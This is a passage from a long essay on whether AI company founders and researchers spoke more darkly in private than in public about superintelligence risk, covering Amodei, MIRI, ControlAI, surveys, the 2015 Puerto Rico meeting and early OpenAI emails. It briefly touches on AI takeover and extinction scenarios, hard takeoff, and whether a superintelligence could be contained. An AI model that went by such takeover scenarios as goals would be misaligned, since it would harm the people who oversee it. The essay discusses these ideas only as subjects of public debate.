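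The Axios reporters added that other leading AI executives had told them the same thing in private, and that Amodei had agreed to go on the record. They also thought the government was saying little, partly because it feared "spooking workers". This is fairly direct evidence of a gap between what AI executives say in private and in public, but it is second-hand and anonymous, and it concerns jobs rather than superintelligence.

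Amodei had promoted his company's products on stage that same day, and he admitted the combination was strange. A columnist at CNN (2025) called him a salesman with an interest in making his product look inevitable. The columnist also quoted an economist who found his vision "wildly unprecedented", since labour productivity had grown only 2 to 3% when businesses adopted computers in the 1980s and 1990s.

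A year later, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Amodei was changing his account. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, which Fortune (2026) described as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings. The forecast runs until 2030 and may yet come true. Critics inside and outside the company could test it because he had made it publicly and given figures. If it fails, however, people may be slower to believe his next warning, which might be about something worse than unemployment.

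### Paul Berg and genetically modified food

Paul Berg, the Nobel prize-winning biologist who organized the 1975 Asilomar meeting, gave a practical reason for telling the public early. When The New York Times asked him in 2009 about the AAAI panel, he warned that if discussion waited until each side was entrenched, people would "talk right past each other", as had happened with genetically modified food.

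Joy reported that by 2000 American regulators had approved about fifty genetically modified crops, and more than half of the world's soybeans contained spliced genes. Shoppers were uneasy and seemed unwilling to accept such food without labels. Brown and Duguid drew the same lesson nine years before Berg did. They wrote that the industry had ignored social concerns and made the people it now needed to educate "profoundly suspicious and hostile". They advised the planners of nanotechnology to consult the public at once, even though useful products were probably decades away.

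Berg's own field does not clearly support his view, however. In 1975, biologists themselves raised concerns about the safety of gene splicing, agreed on guidelines and carried on with their research. Genetically modified food still met fierce opposition some twenty years later. Perhaps discussing laboratory safety did nothing to prepare people for changes to their food, in which case companies should have started a new discussion before they sold the crops. Or perhaps early engagement helps less than Berg believed. One industry's history cannot settle the question, because nobody knows how shoppers would have reacted if the companies had spoken sooner.

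Berg's argument also appeals only to those who want the public to accept the technology. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone does not want to soften opposition to it. If a company consults people only to win their consent, they may also notice that they cannot refuse, and trust the company less than before.

### Whether to campaign or work quietly

The people most afraid of superintelligence disagreed for years about whether to tell the public. In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Grace wrote that AI safety advocates had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing AI down. She agreed with another writer that the subject seemed almost taboo.

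She listed the reasons she had heard. A slowdown would mostly affect the United States and the more careful companies, so reckless developers would build advanced AI first. Persuading the public looked hopeless when even AI professors were unconvinced. Regulators would not understand what they were regulating. Many advocates also had friends at AI companies and needed their goodwill to get safety taken seriously there. She quoted Steven Byrnes, who expected a push for regulation to fail and to leave AI researchers thinking of safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". The advocates were mainly worried about losing a race and offending the companies, and hardly any of their reasons had to do with public panic.

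Grace answered the argument about races with a simple game. Two players own ten units each, and it costs one unit to build a powerful AI. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, but if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. If your rival builds, you lose six units on average by building too and ten by holding back. If your rival holds back, you lose one unit on average by building and nothing by holding back. Each player should therefore copy the other, so two players who understand the danger, and trust each other to understand it, can both stop.

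The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster. With Grace's payoffs, building alone is worthwhile whenever that chance is below 45%, and the researchers she surveyed estimated that it was far lower. She pointed out that the payoffs were invented and that the loss from extinction would be much more than ten times the cost of building an AI. A larger loss would lower the threshold, so the game at least shows that a race is not inevitable.

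Her other answers were less formal. She had discussed the danger with taxi drivers, a make-up artist and her therapist, and had found strangers easy to talk to and often already worried. These are anecdotes, but her opponents had offered little better evidence that the public was unreachable. She did not think that asking people not to endanger the world betrayed a friendship. She also thought ignorant regulation would be good enough, because badly designed rules slow things down very effectively. Atkinson and others who favour reassuring the public could quote that last point as proof of what they fear.

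MIRI changed its approach the following year. It had mainly done research and spoken mainly to technical people, but it no longer expected the research to succeed in time. Its leaders were also surprised by how sensibly the public responded. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week, and Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum by asking attendees how likely they thought doom was.

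In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI. Its staff had rejected advice to be more diplomatic, partly because many people at more cautious organisations agreed with them in private but offered only a "watered-down version" in public. MIRI also asked anyone who had kept quiet about the danger, or discussed it only with other insiders, to start talking to friends and family. If MIRI is right, safety advocates too were saying less in public than in private, and did so for tactical reasons.

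Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, added a dissent to the strategy update. She expected that, over the next one to three years, influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building agreement among scientists would achieve more than hoping for major regulation. She wanted stronger technical evidence, aimed at government advisers and regulators rather than the general public. One reader feared that if making AI safe turned out to be easier than MIRI had said, it would lose its credibility on every other subject. Another, commenting on MIRI's communications plan, complained that Yudkowsky had no good record of predicting AI progress.

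The campaign's main product was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, which reached number seven on a New York Times bestseller list. MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI made this claim in an appeal for donations, though it also admitted that it was too early to judge the book's effect.

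The campaign group ControlAI gives politicians a blunt message in private meetings. Its *Direct Institutional Plan* is to design policies to prevent superintelligence, then inform everyone involved in the democratic process and ask them to take a position. Its staff began by writing to every member of the British parliament. ControlAI (2026) reports that by January 2026 more than 110 had supported the campaign, about half of those it had briefed. Many had never heard of the danger before the meeting. Politicians who accept such an invitation are probably more receptive than those who ignore it, and adding one's name to a campaign is a small commitment.

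Changing the law is harder. In March 2026 eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored an amendment that treated superintelligence as a possible cause of a security emergency, as *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support Sobel's bill, but the government declined, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

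Blunt warnings have drawn legislators' attention but have not yet led to a ban. Quiet work also has a mixed record. Grace noted that many people worried about AI safety had gone to work on making AI more powerful, and that some now ran the companies doing it.

### A worked comparison

The two sides need to establish whether an early warning would save more lives than a backlash would take. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a new technology has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that would kill 10 million people, an expected loss of 200,000 lives. An early warning would lead to precautions that remove 5% of this danger, saving 10,000 lives on average. But it would also have a 30% chance of causing a backlash that delayed useful products by two years. Those products would save 20,000 lives a year, so a backlash would lead to 40,000 deaths, which at a 30% chance is an expected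 loss of 12,000 lives. An insider who believed these figures would keep quiet, because the warning would be expected to cause 2,000 more deaths than it prevented.

The table changes only the share of the danger that the warning removes.

| Share of danger removed (invented) | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost to backlash | Net effect of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40,000 | 12,000 | 28,000 saved |
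| 6% | 12,000 | 12,000 | none |
| 5% | 10,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 lost |
| 1% | 2,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 lost |
| −5% (the warning backfires) | −10,000 | 12,000 | 22,000 lost |

Whether to warn the public early depends mainly on this share, because it is the hardest figure to estimate and the only one that can be negative. Even if a backlash were certain, a warning would be worthwhile if it removed more than 20% of the danger. Historians can estimate how long past backlashes lasted, but there is no similar record of how far a public warning reduces the danger from superintelligence.

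A larger disaster would lower the share needed to break even. But if Byrnes was right that campaigning turns AI researchers against safety, the warning might increase the danger, and then a larger disaster would strengthen the case for silence.

Berg's argument changes the expected harm from backlash instead. The calculation so far has assumed that silence prevents a backlash. Suppose the public will find out anyway, and that discovering it late has a 50% chance of causing the same two-year delay. The expected loss is then 20,000 lives with silence and 12,000 with an early warning. Speaking early would therefore be better unless it increased the danger by more than 4%.

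The calculation also treats every delay as a loss. MIRI and ControlAI want enough opposition to stop companies from building superintelligence, so in their view the warning would save lives by causing delay. A backlash would do very little harm if it stopped superintelligence and left medical AI alone, but it would lead to deaths without making anyone safer if it delayed hospitals' use of AI while the leading companies carried on.

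## Two explanations that need no secrecy: disbelief and promotion

The cases for reassurance and for disclosure both assume that insiders knew something alarming and could choose whether to share it. Two other views do not need that assumption. The disbelief view is that hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and the promotion view is that companies talk up the danger for their own benefit.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in public and policy debates often treat AGI as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy", while scientists and engineers in the industry pursue it as "an entirely serious goal" (quoted in *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini, 2025). If she was right, insiders and the public still had very different views of AGI in 2024, even though the companies had announced their goal openly.

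### How the subject lost its respectability

In 1993 Vinge forecast that "the general critics of machine sapience will have good press" for a while, and he thought they would partly deserve it. He wrote that it was probably foolish to expect anyone to build a mind equal to a human one before computers matched the brain's raw power. He expected the idea of the Singularity to become commonplace as the event approached. He also remarked that radical ideas, which in the 1960s had taken decades to reach the wider culture, now took about eighteen months, though his own idea took much longer.

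The Singularity's association with prophecy may explain part of the delay. Fisher and Severini describe how Ray Kurzweil called it humanity's "destiny" and predicted that intelligence would spread from Earth and "saturate" the universe. Critics accused him of preaching, and some people who shared his expectations about AI dropped the movement's vocabulary to avoid the same charge. Much earlier, in 1909, the historian Henry Adams had extrapolated from the doubling of coal production to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Readers in 1950 also had little reason to trust a forecast based on coal production, although its date now looks surprisingly good.

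DeepMind's founders worked under this stigma. Shane Legg helped to popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s, when talking about it "would put you on the lunatic fringe", according to a quotation in the encyclopaedia entry *Shane Legg*. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis told a conference in San Francisco that he was going to discuss approaches to building AGI, but he stalled before saying the term. A journalist, in an account reprinted by the petroleum engineers' society SPE, guesses that he had just realised he was stating his ambition out loud, but Hassabis may simply have been nervous.

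Legg was more open in job interviews. In 2023 he told TIME that he would often raise how soon AGI might arrive, and what risks it could pose, to see how applicants reacted. Lila Ibrahim, now the company's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. But Legg also discussed the danger to human survival publicly, in a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a web forum where many readers already shared his concern.

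The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, blames "pessimism aversion" rather than ridicule. This is his term for the habit of looking away from frightening prospects. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he had met it throughout his career and always felt like "the weirdo in the corner". His book *The Coming Wave* (2023), as extracted in *The pessimism aversion trap is our tendency to look away*, links the habit to people in secure and powerful positions. He argues that they can cope with superficial change but struggle to accept a real challenge to their world order.

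An executive who finds AGI silly may change his mind when he sees a better machine, but one who finds it unbearable may keep avoiding the subject. Suleyman's explanation is hard to test because, from outside, an executive who avoids the argument looks much like one who has weighed it and rejected it for good reasons. Accepting the danger did not stop Suleyman from building AI. When he gave the interview, his new company was planning to train models far larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best.

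Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest claim of this kind in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published online in June 2024. He estimated that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was about to happen. He must have meant people who expected AGI within a few years and took the prospect seriously enough to act on it, because many more had heard of it. A year earlier, many of the best-known people in AI had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. His figure was a guess, and it was flattering to anyone who agreed with him.

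### What disbelief leaves unexplained

Disbelief explains the public's inattention better than it explains how insiders spoke. Stigma can create a gap between private and public talk, because a researcher who fears ridicule has a reason to tone down what he says in public. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that this was still happening. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", though he hears the same people express fear. If Coxon is right, newspaper readers get a milder account than colleagues do, even though nobody has ordered secrecy. He is a single witness, and he was publicly accusing his former employers of recklessness.

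Scientists also helped to create the disbelief. In 2009, the AAAI panel wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, so a newspaper editor who ignored the Singularity was following the experts' advice. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that when its survey was conducted in 2012–13, some people were worried about superintelligence, while others ignored it or considered it science fiction. The experts who answered the survey expected machines to go from roughly human level to superintelligence in less than thirty years.

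By 2016 many AI researchers took the intelligence explosion seriously, at least in their survey answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023. One question presented the argument that, once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, AI would do nearly all research and could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In all three surveys the median researcher gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Opinion may have shifted after the successes of deep learning. Researchers may also have been willing to admit on a form what they would have been embarrassed to say at a conference, and the surveys cannot separate these two explanations.

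Some experts had never come across the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that only 21% of the respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that an AI with almost any goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources. Learning the theory may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to look it up.

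The disbelief view works best for the years before 2023. It cannot explain why a company would withhold something from people who had already begun to believe it.

### Advertising, distraction and a barrier to rivals

The promotion view became popular again in September 2026. After Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis agreed with him. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) describes a worldwide argument over whether the danger was real or "some kind of convenient business ploy".

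People who suspect a ploy disagree about how it works. Some think the warnings are advertising, since an AI clever enough to kill everyone must also be clever enough to do useful work for a business. Others think they distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that vague talk of extinction serves as "a smokescreen" for more urgent and mundane problems. Intelligibberish sets out a version that blames researchers and campaigners more than companies. On this reading, a small and well-funded group has captured the policy debate, and its spending on a hypothetical superintelligence takes money away from work on present problems, such as checking hiring programs for bias.

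The third suspicion is that companies want rules their rivals cannot afford to follow. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fisher and Severini, wrote in 2023 that some chief executives stood to profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". In 2026 Jensen Huang made a related charge, that AI companies really want relief from existing laws. Chinese critics suspect a national motive instead and have called the American slowdown proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

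A safety rule could protect a large company from smaller competitors. Suppose a government requires tests that cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The rule would have this effect even if the people who wrote it were sincerely terrified. Andreessen accepted that such people exist and called them "naive ideologues".

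Coverage of one worry can also distract from the other without anyone planning it, because a newspaper that prints one story has less room for another. But researchers don't seem to treat the two worries as competing much. In the 2023 survey, more than half thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern, and respondents also broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority.

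### Alexander's reply

In October 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called all three suspicions "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argued that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

His evidence that Amodei's fear is more than promotion is strong, because Amodei expressed it years before he had any software to sell. In October 2013, in a long debate on strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others that MIRI posted on its website, he discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped competing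 organisations would cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI companies form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO.

Others have risked or given up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions too. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit group and later put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at 50%. By September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Non-profit groups also raise money from worried people, but their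 staff could usually earn far more at the companies they criticise.

Alexander is less careful about Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google from 2013 until 2023, when, as Alexander himself reports, he quit. Hinton left to warn people, which still supports Alexander's point. Alexander could have made more of LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If the promotion view were right, one would expect LeCun to sound alarmed.

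### The survey of AI researchers

Alexander cites the 2024 round of a survey by AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace is lead researcher, to show that independent experts are worried. By his account, it covered 1,580 people who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He adds that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

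The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 round were slightly less concerned. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The median answer was 5% on most wordings and 10% on one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. On the most general wording, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats these figures. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

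A median of 5% means that at least half of the researchers answered 5% or less. The claim that over half answered 10% or more would therefore have been false for most wordings of the question in 2023 and about right for one. Alexander's figure is believable for 2024, but only if researchers had become more worried within a year or the figure comes from a wording that draws higher answers.

The survey's other results suggest that small differences mean little. Researchers who estimated when machines would be able to do every task gave a combined forecast of an even chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every job, and their combined forecast was 2116, about seventy years later, although the two events are nearly the same. Most of the researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

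A reader of AI Impacts' announcement raised another problem. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted had replied, and worried people may have been keener to do so. If 30% of all researchers would give at least a 10% chance of extinction, and they were twice as likely as others to answer, they would make up 46% of the replies, which is within the range the 2023 survey found. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is some evidence against it, but nobody can check the opinions of people who did not reply. Selection can matter. When an audience at a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same question before the speakers began, the mean answer was 50.5%.

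Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers which one thing worried them most, and only 3% named a threat to human existence, as Intelligibberish reports. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by general misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. This does not contradict Grace's survey, because someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about a harm that is almost certain. Respondents could also name only one thing, and the four most common answers together account for just 37% of them. But the result makes it harder to say that the typical academic is as alarmed as Amodei.

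Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at leading companies. Company staff may know more, believers may be more likely to take those jobs, or working around people who expect an explosion may make it seem more likely. The sample is too small to distinguish between these explanations, but the difference is evidence against Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned".

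Even so, the strongest form of the promotion view, that marketing departments invented the fear, is wrong, because thousands of academics give the feared outcome a one-in-twenty chance. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026 more than half of the researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

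### Sincere beliefs that also pay

Samrat X and Sharma suggest that AI bosses may be trying to fool the public and that AI may also kill everyone. Alexander's evidence does not rule this out. It shows that Amodei had his fear before his company existed, but a person can hold a belief for years and still choose to express it when it helps him. He can also sincerely prefer the remedy that does his own company the least harm. The evidence about Amodei doesn't apply to Altman or Musk, whose records must be examined separately.

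A company may have more than one motive. Hedley recalled that when he proposed his coalition, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. An official statement from such a company might satisfy Hedley because it was true and Brockman because it was good for business.

Examining the laws a company asks for is therefore more useful than guessing whether it is sincere. If its proposed law would bind its own largest models and exempt small developers, the cartel theory looks weak. If the law would require an expensive licence from everyone, the theory looks stronger, even if the company's founder is frightened. Alexander's remark that a plot would be dumb has some force, since a company that persuades legislators its product could kill everyone cannot control which law they write, though companies do sometimes adopt foolish plans.

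### What private papers should show

Each view implies something different about what insiders wrote when they did not expect the public to read it. The reassurance and disclosure views are advice, so what they imply depends on whether insiders followed it.

| View | What private papers should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | The same opinions as in public, with complaints that nobody listens | Believers agreeing to hide their fears from people who would have listened |
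| Promotion, with invented fear | Calm in private and alarm in public, with plans to use the alarm | Serious fear in private, especially before there was anything to sell |
| Promotion, with sincere fear | Real fear, alongside remarks on how a warning would help with investors, recruits or rules | Warnings that the writers expected to harm the company and gave anyway |
| Reassurance, if insiders followed it | More fear in private than in public, with worry about a backlash as the reason | Silence that the writers explain by rivals, misuse or embarrassment |
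| Disclosure, if insiders ignored it | Specific dangers or forecasts that the writers kept from the public | Prompt publication of the same facts |

One person's papers could support several of the views that the table presents as rivals. For example, a founder might have feared ridicule in 2010, competitors in 2016 and regulators in 2026.

Anonymous surveys are a rough substitute for private papers, because people who fear embarrassment should give higher estimates of the risk when they answer anonymously. A commenter on the forum post *Existential risk from AI survey results* found that the data did not fit this prediction. Three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower estimates than the post's survey, which was also anonymous. Anonymity cannot explain a difference between anonymous surveys, so the choice of people and questions probably mattered more. A better test would compare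 what the same person wrote in private and said in public in the same year.

Private letters can mislead as well. A founder writing to a rich donor or trying to recruit a frightened scientist has as much reason to exaggerate the danger as one speaking to a newspaper. Notes he wrote for himself, or messages to colleagues he had no reason to persuade, are better evidence of what he believed.

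## What founders wrote in private and said in public

I. J. Good began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1998 he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". Hardly anyone read this remark until after his death.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary film-maker James Barrat describes how he came across a short biography that Good had written of himself. The IEEE Computer Society had given Good an award and asked him for a biography. Good wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, Good's friend and assistant for thirty years, later gave Barrat a copy. In it, Good wrote that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. The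 New Statesman (2023) has since quoted the passage for general readers.

The note is much darker than the paper, but Good wrote it thirty-three years later and had plainly changed his mind. He was concealing his views only if he still sounded hopeful in public in the late 1990s, and Barrat gives no example of that. Good had also sent the note to a professional society, which suggests he wasn't trying to keep it secret. He gave no reason for leaving it unread. Pendleton took some time to remember the note, so Good had probably not talked about it much in private either.

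Parts of his early work were gloomy, and he published them. In a 1962 book chapter, he expected intelligent machines to cause unemployment and, by eliminating disease, overpopulation. He hoped the machines would suggest remedies for these problems.

### The Puerto Rico conference, January 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before, hosted about 80 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a long weekend of talks about AI. The guests included Elon Musk, the three founders of DeepMind, Google's general counsel, and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher who co-founded OpenAI later that year. Bostrom, Vinge and Yudkowsky also came. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel, helped organise the event.

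The organisers of the Puerto Rico AI safety conference admitted no journalists and applied a stricter version of the Chatham House Rule. The rule normally lets people repeat what they heard as long as they do not identify the speaker, but here nobody could share another person's statements without permission. This was "to facilitate candid and constructive discussions", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

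The organisers were open about the subject. That October they published the programme, with slides from 13 of the 17 talks. One three-hour session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had talks by Bostrom, Selman, Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and a panel that included Vinge, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg. They were to discuss the likely outcomes of an explosion and whether anyone could contain a superintelligent machine. The published slides include none from Musk or Demis Hassabis, who may not have used any.

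An open letter came out of the conference. Conn (2015) reports in *2015*, a newsletter for the institute, that the letter called for research to make AI more robust and beneficial, and that essentially everyone present had signed it by the end. Thousands of others later signed, including the physicist Stephen Hawking. Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research, and by July it had awarded $7 million to 37 teams. The BBC, the Financial Times and Wired covered the letter, so the public heard about the result of the meeting even though reporters had missed the discussion.

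The letter was almost certainly milder than what the most worried guests said in the room. Conn writes that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference. A text that nearly all of them would sign could not have said that superintelligence was likely to kill everyone. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already published their fears, and the sceptics had no darker view to hide. Because the rule still protects the discussion, outsiders cannot compare it with the letter.

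Privacy can also make people on either side of the debate more candid. A professor could admit to being frightened without facing criticism from colleagues, or tell Musk that he was talking nonsense without a newspaper reporting it.

The organisers came closest to mentioning public hostility in the printed programme's notes for the session on law. They wrote that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the manufacturers would get 16,000 lawsuits rather than 16,000 thank-you notes. This worry was about cars and a backlash in the courts.

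### Altman's letter on regulation

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote two posts called *Machine intelligence* on his public blog in February and March 2015. He described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and asked governments to regulate it.

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" and promised that it would "aggressively support all regulation". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails released by OpenAI and through Musk's later lawsuit.

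Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. A lab of seven to ten people would try to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. If it was unclear what that meant, Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, would decide.

He then turned to a letter calling for regulation, which he and Musk had evidently discussed before. He wrote that the right plan was "to wait for this to get going" and then release the letter with a message saying that, now that they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk's name off the letter, and suspected that more people would be willing to support it once it was out. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

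Altman's view of the danger was the same in private as in public, though he was more resigned in private. In March he wrote on his blog that superhuman AI could end humanity. By June he intended to build a general AI himself, but his readers did not know this, and OpenAI did not announce its existence until December. Founders often keep a company quiet for six months, but few have described what they are building as a threat to everyone.

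The plan for the letter is harder to excuse, and is the clearest case in these emails of founders timing a public statement to suit their own project. Altman may have thought that the head of an AI lab would be more persuasive than an investor. He may have wanted to get started before regulators took an interest, or to look responsible when the lab was announced. The email fits all three explanations, and his only hint of a reason is the remark about winning support. He did not suggest that the letter would frighten anyone. He had already asked for regulation on his blog, so his view was public and he was delaying only the campaign for it. The emails never mention the letter again.

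### Writing the announcement

The founders discussed the public directly in November 2015, when Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent Musk a draft of the announcement. Brockman did not want "to pull any punches" and was comfortable with a stronger message. He mostly wanted to impress researchers whom OpenAI might hire. Musk preferred to write for ordinary readers because he saw a lot of value in "having the public root for us to succeed", and he suggested a separate, longer version for recruits.

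By 8 December Musk had moved closer to Brockman's position. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he told Altman. The opening paragraphs they then exchanged covered the benefits of AI, the lack of any duty to make profits, and the low pay. Neither man mentioned extinction in them, although Altman had written about it on his blog nine months earlier. Further down, the published announcement said that human-level AI could damage society if people built or used it incorrectly.

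The opening was milder than Altman's earlier public statements, to help with recruitment. This was promotion, but not the kind that critics of AI companies usually describe. The founders hoped to gain by sounding optimistic, and they treated the public as possible supporters rather than as people who might panic.

Musk wanted to announce $1 billion instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not seem "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He told Brockman that he would cover whatever others did not give. He testified in 2026 that he had given about $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

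### How open OpenAI meant to be

On 2 January 2016 someone, apparently Hassabis, emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a rocket and to object to his recent interviews praising open-source AI. The sender's name is redacted in the copies released in 2024. The sender argued that giving everything away might make the world less safe, and linked to an essay on the subject from Scott Alexander's earlier blog.

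Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within an hour. The essay was about a "hard takeoff", a sudden and very fast rise in an AI's abilities. If such a takeoff is possible and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing all of OpenAI's methods could let an unscrupulous person with enough computing power skip the work on safety and reach the takeoff first.

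Sutskever accepted the argument. He wrote that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

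Three weeks before the launch, Altman had already told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Sutskever wanted secrecy in the future to prevent misuse, but the reason he gave in his email for being open at present was that scientists like to work where they can publish.

Eleven weeks later a fact-checker from Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman sent Musk his proposed answer on 21 March, and Musk thought it sounded good. Brockman wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology".

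Brockman was therefore willing to tell a journalist the main point of Sutskever's email. Sutskever had written that it "will" make sense to be less open, but Brockman wrote only that it "might", and he left out Sutskever's point about recruitment. The draft complicates both the accusation that OpenAI secretly planned to become less open and the claim that the company was completely frank.

Brockman's answer to a second question differed more from the private view, which was darker. The fact-checker asked whether putting advanced AI into as many hands as possible was humanity's best protection against a dangerous AI in private hands. Brockman proposed to say that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, though he did not claim to have all the answers. But a hard takeoff would leave one AI far ahead of the rest, so this protection would fail in the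 case that Sutskever had discussed in January. Brockman gave no reason for leaving this case out, and he may not have shared Sutskever's concern.

OpenAI made Sutskever's conclusion plainer to the public in April 2018, 27 months after his private email, when it published its Charter, a statement of principles. The Charter, which Altman sent to Musk in draft on 2 April, said that OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

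### Forecasts and rivalries

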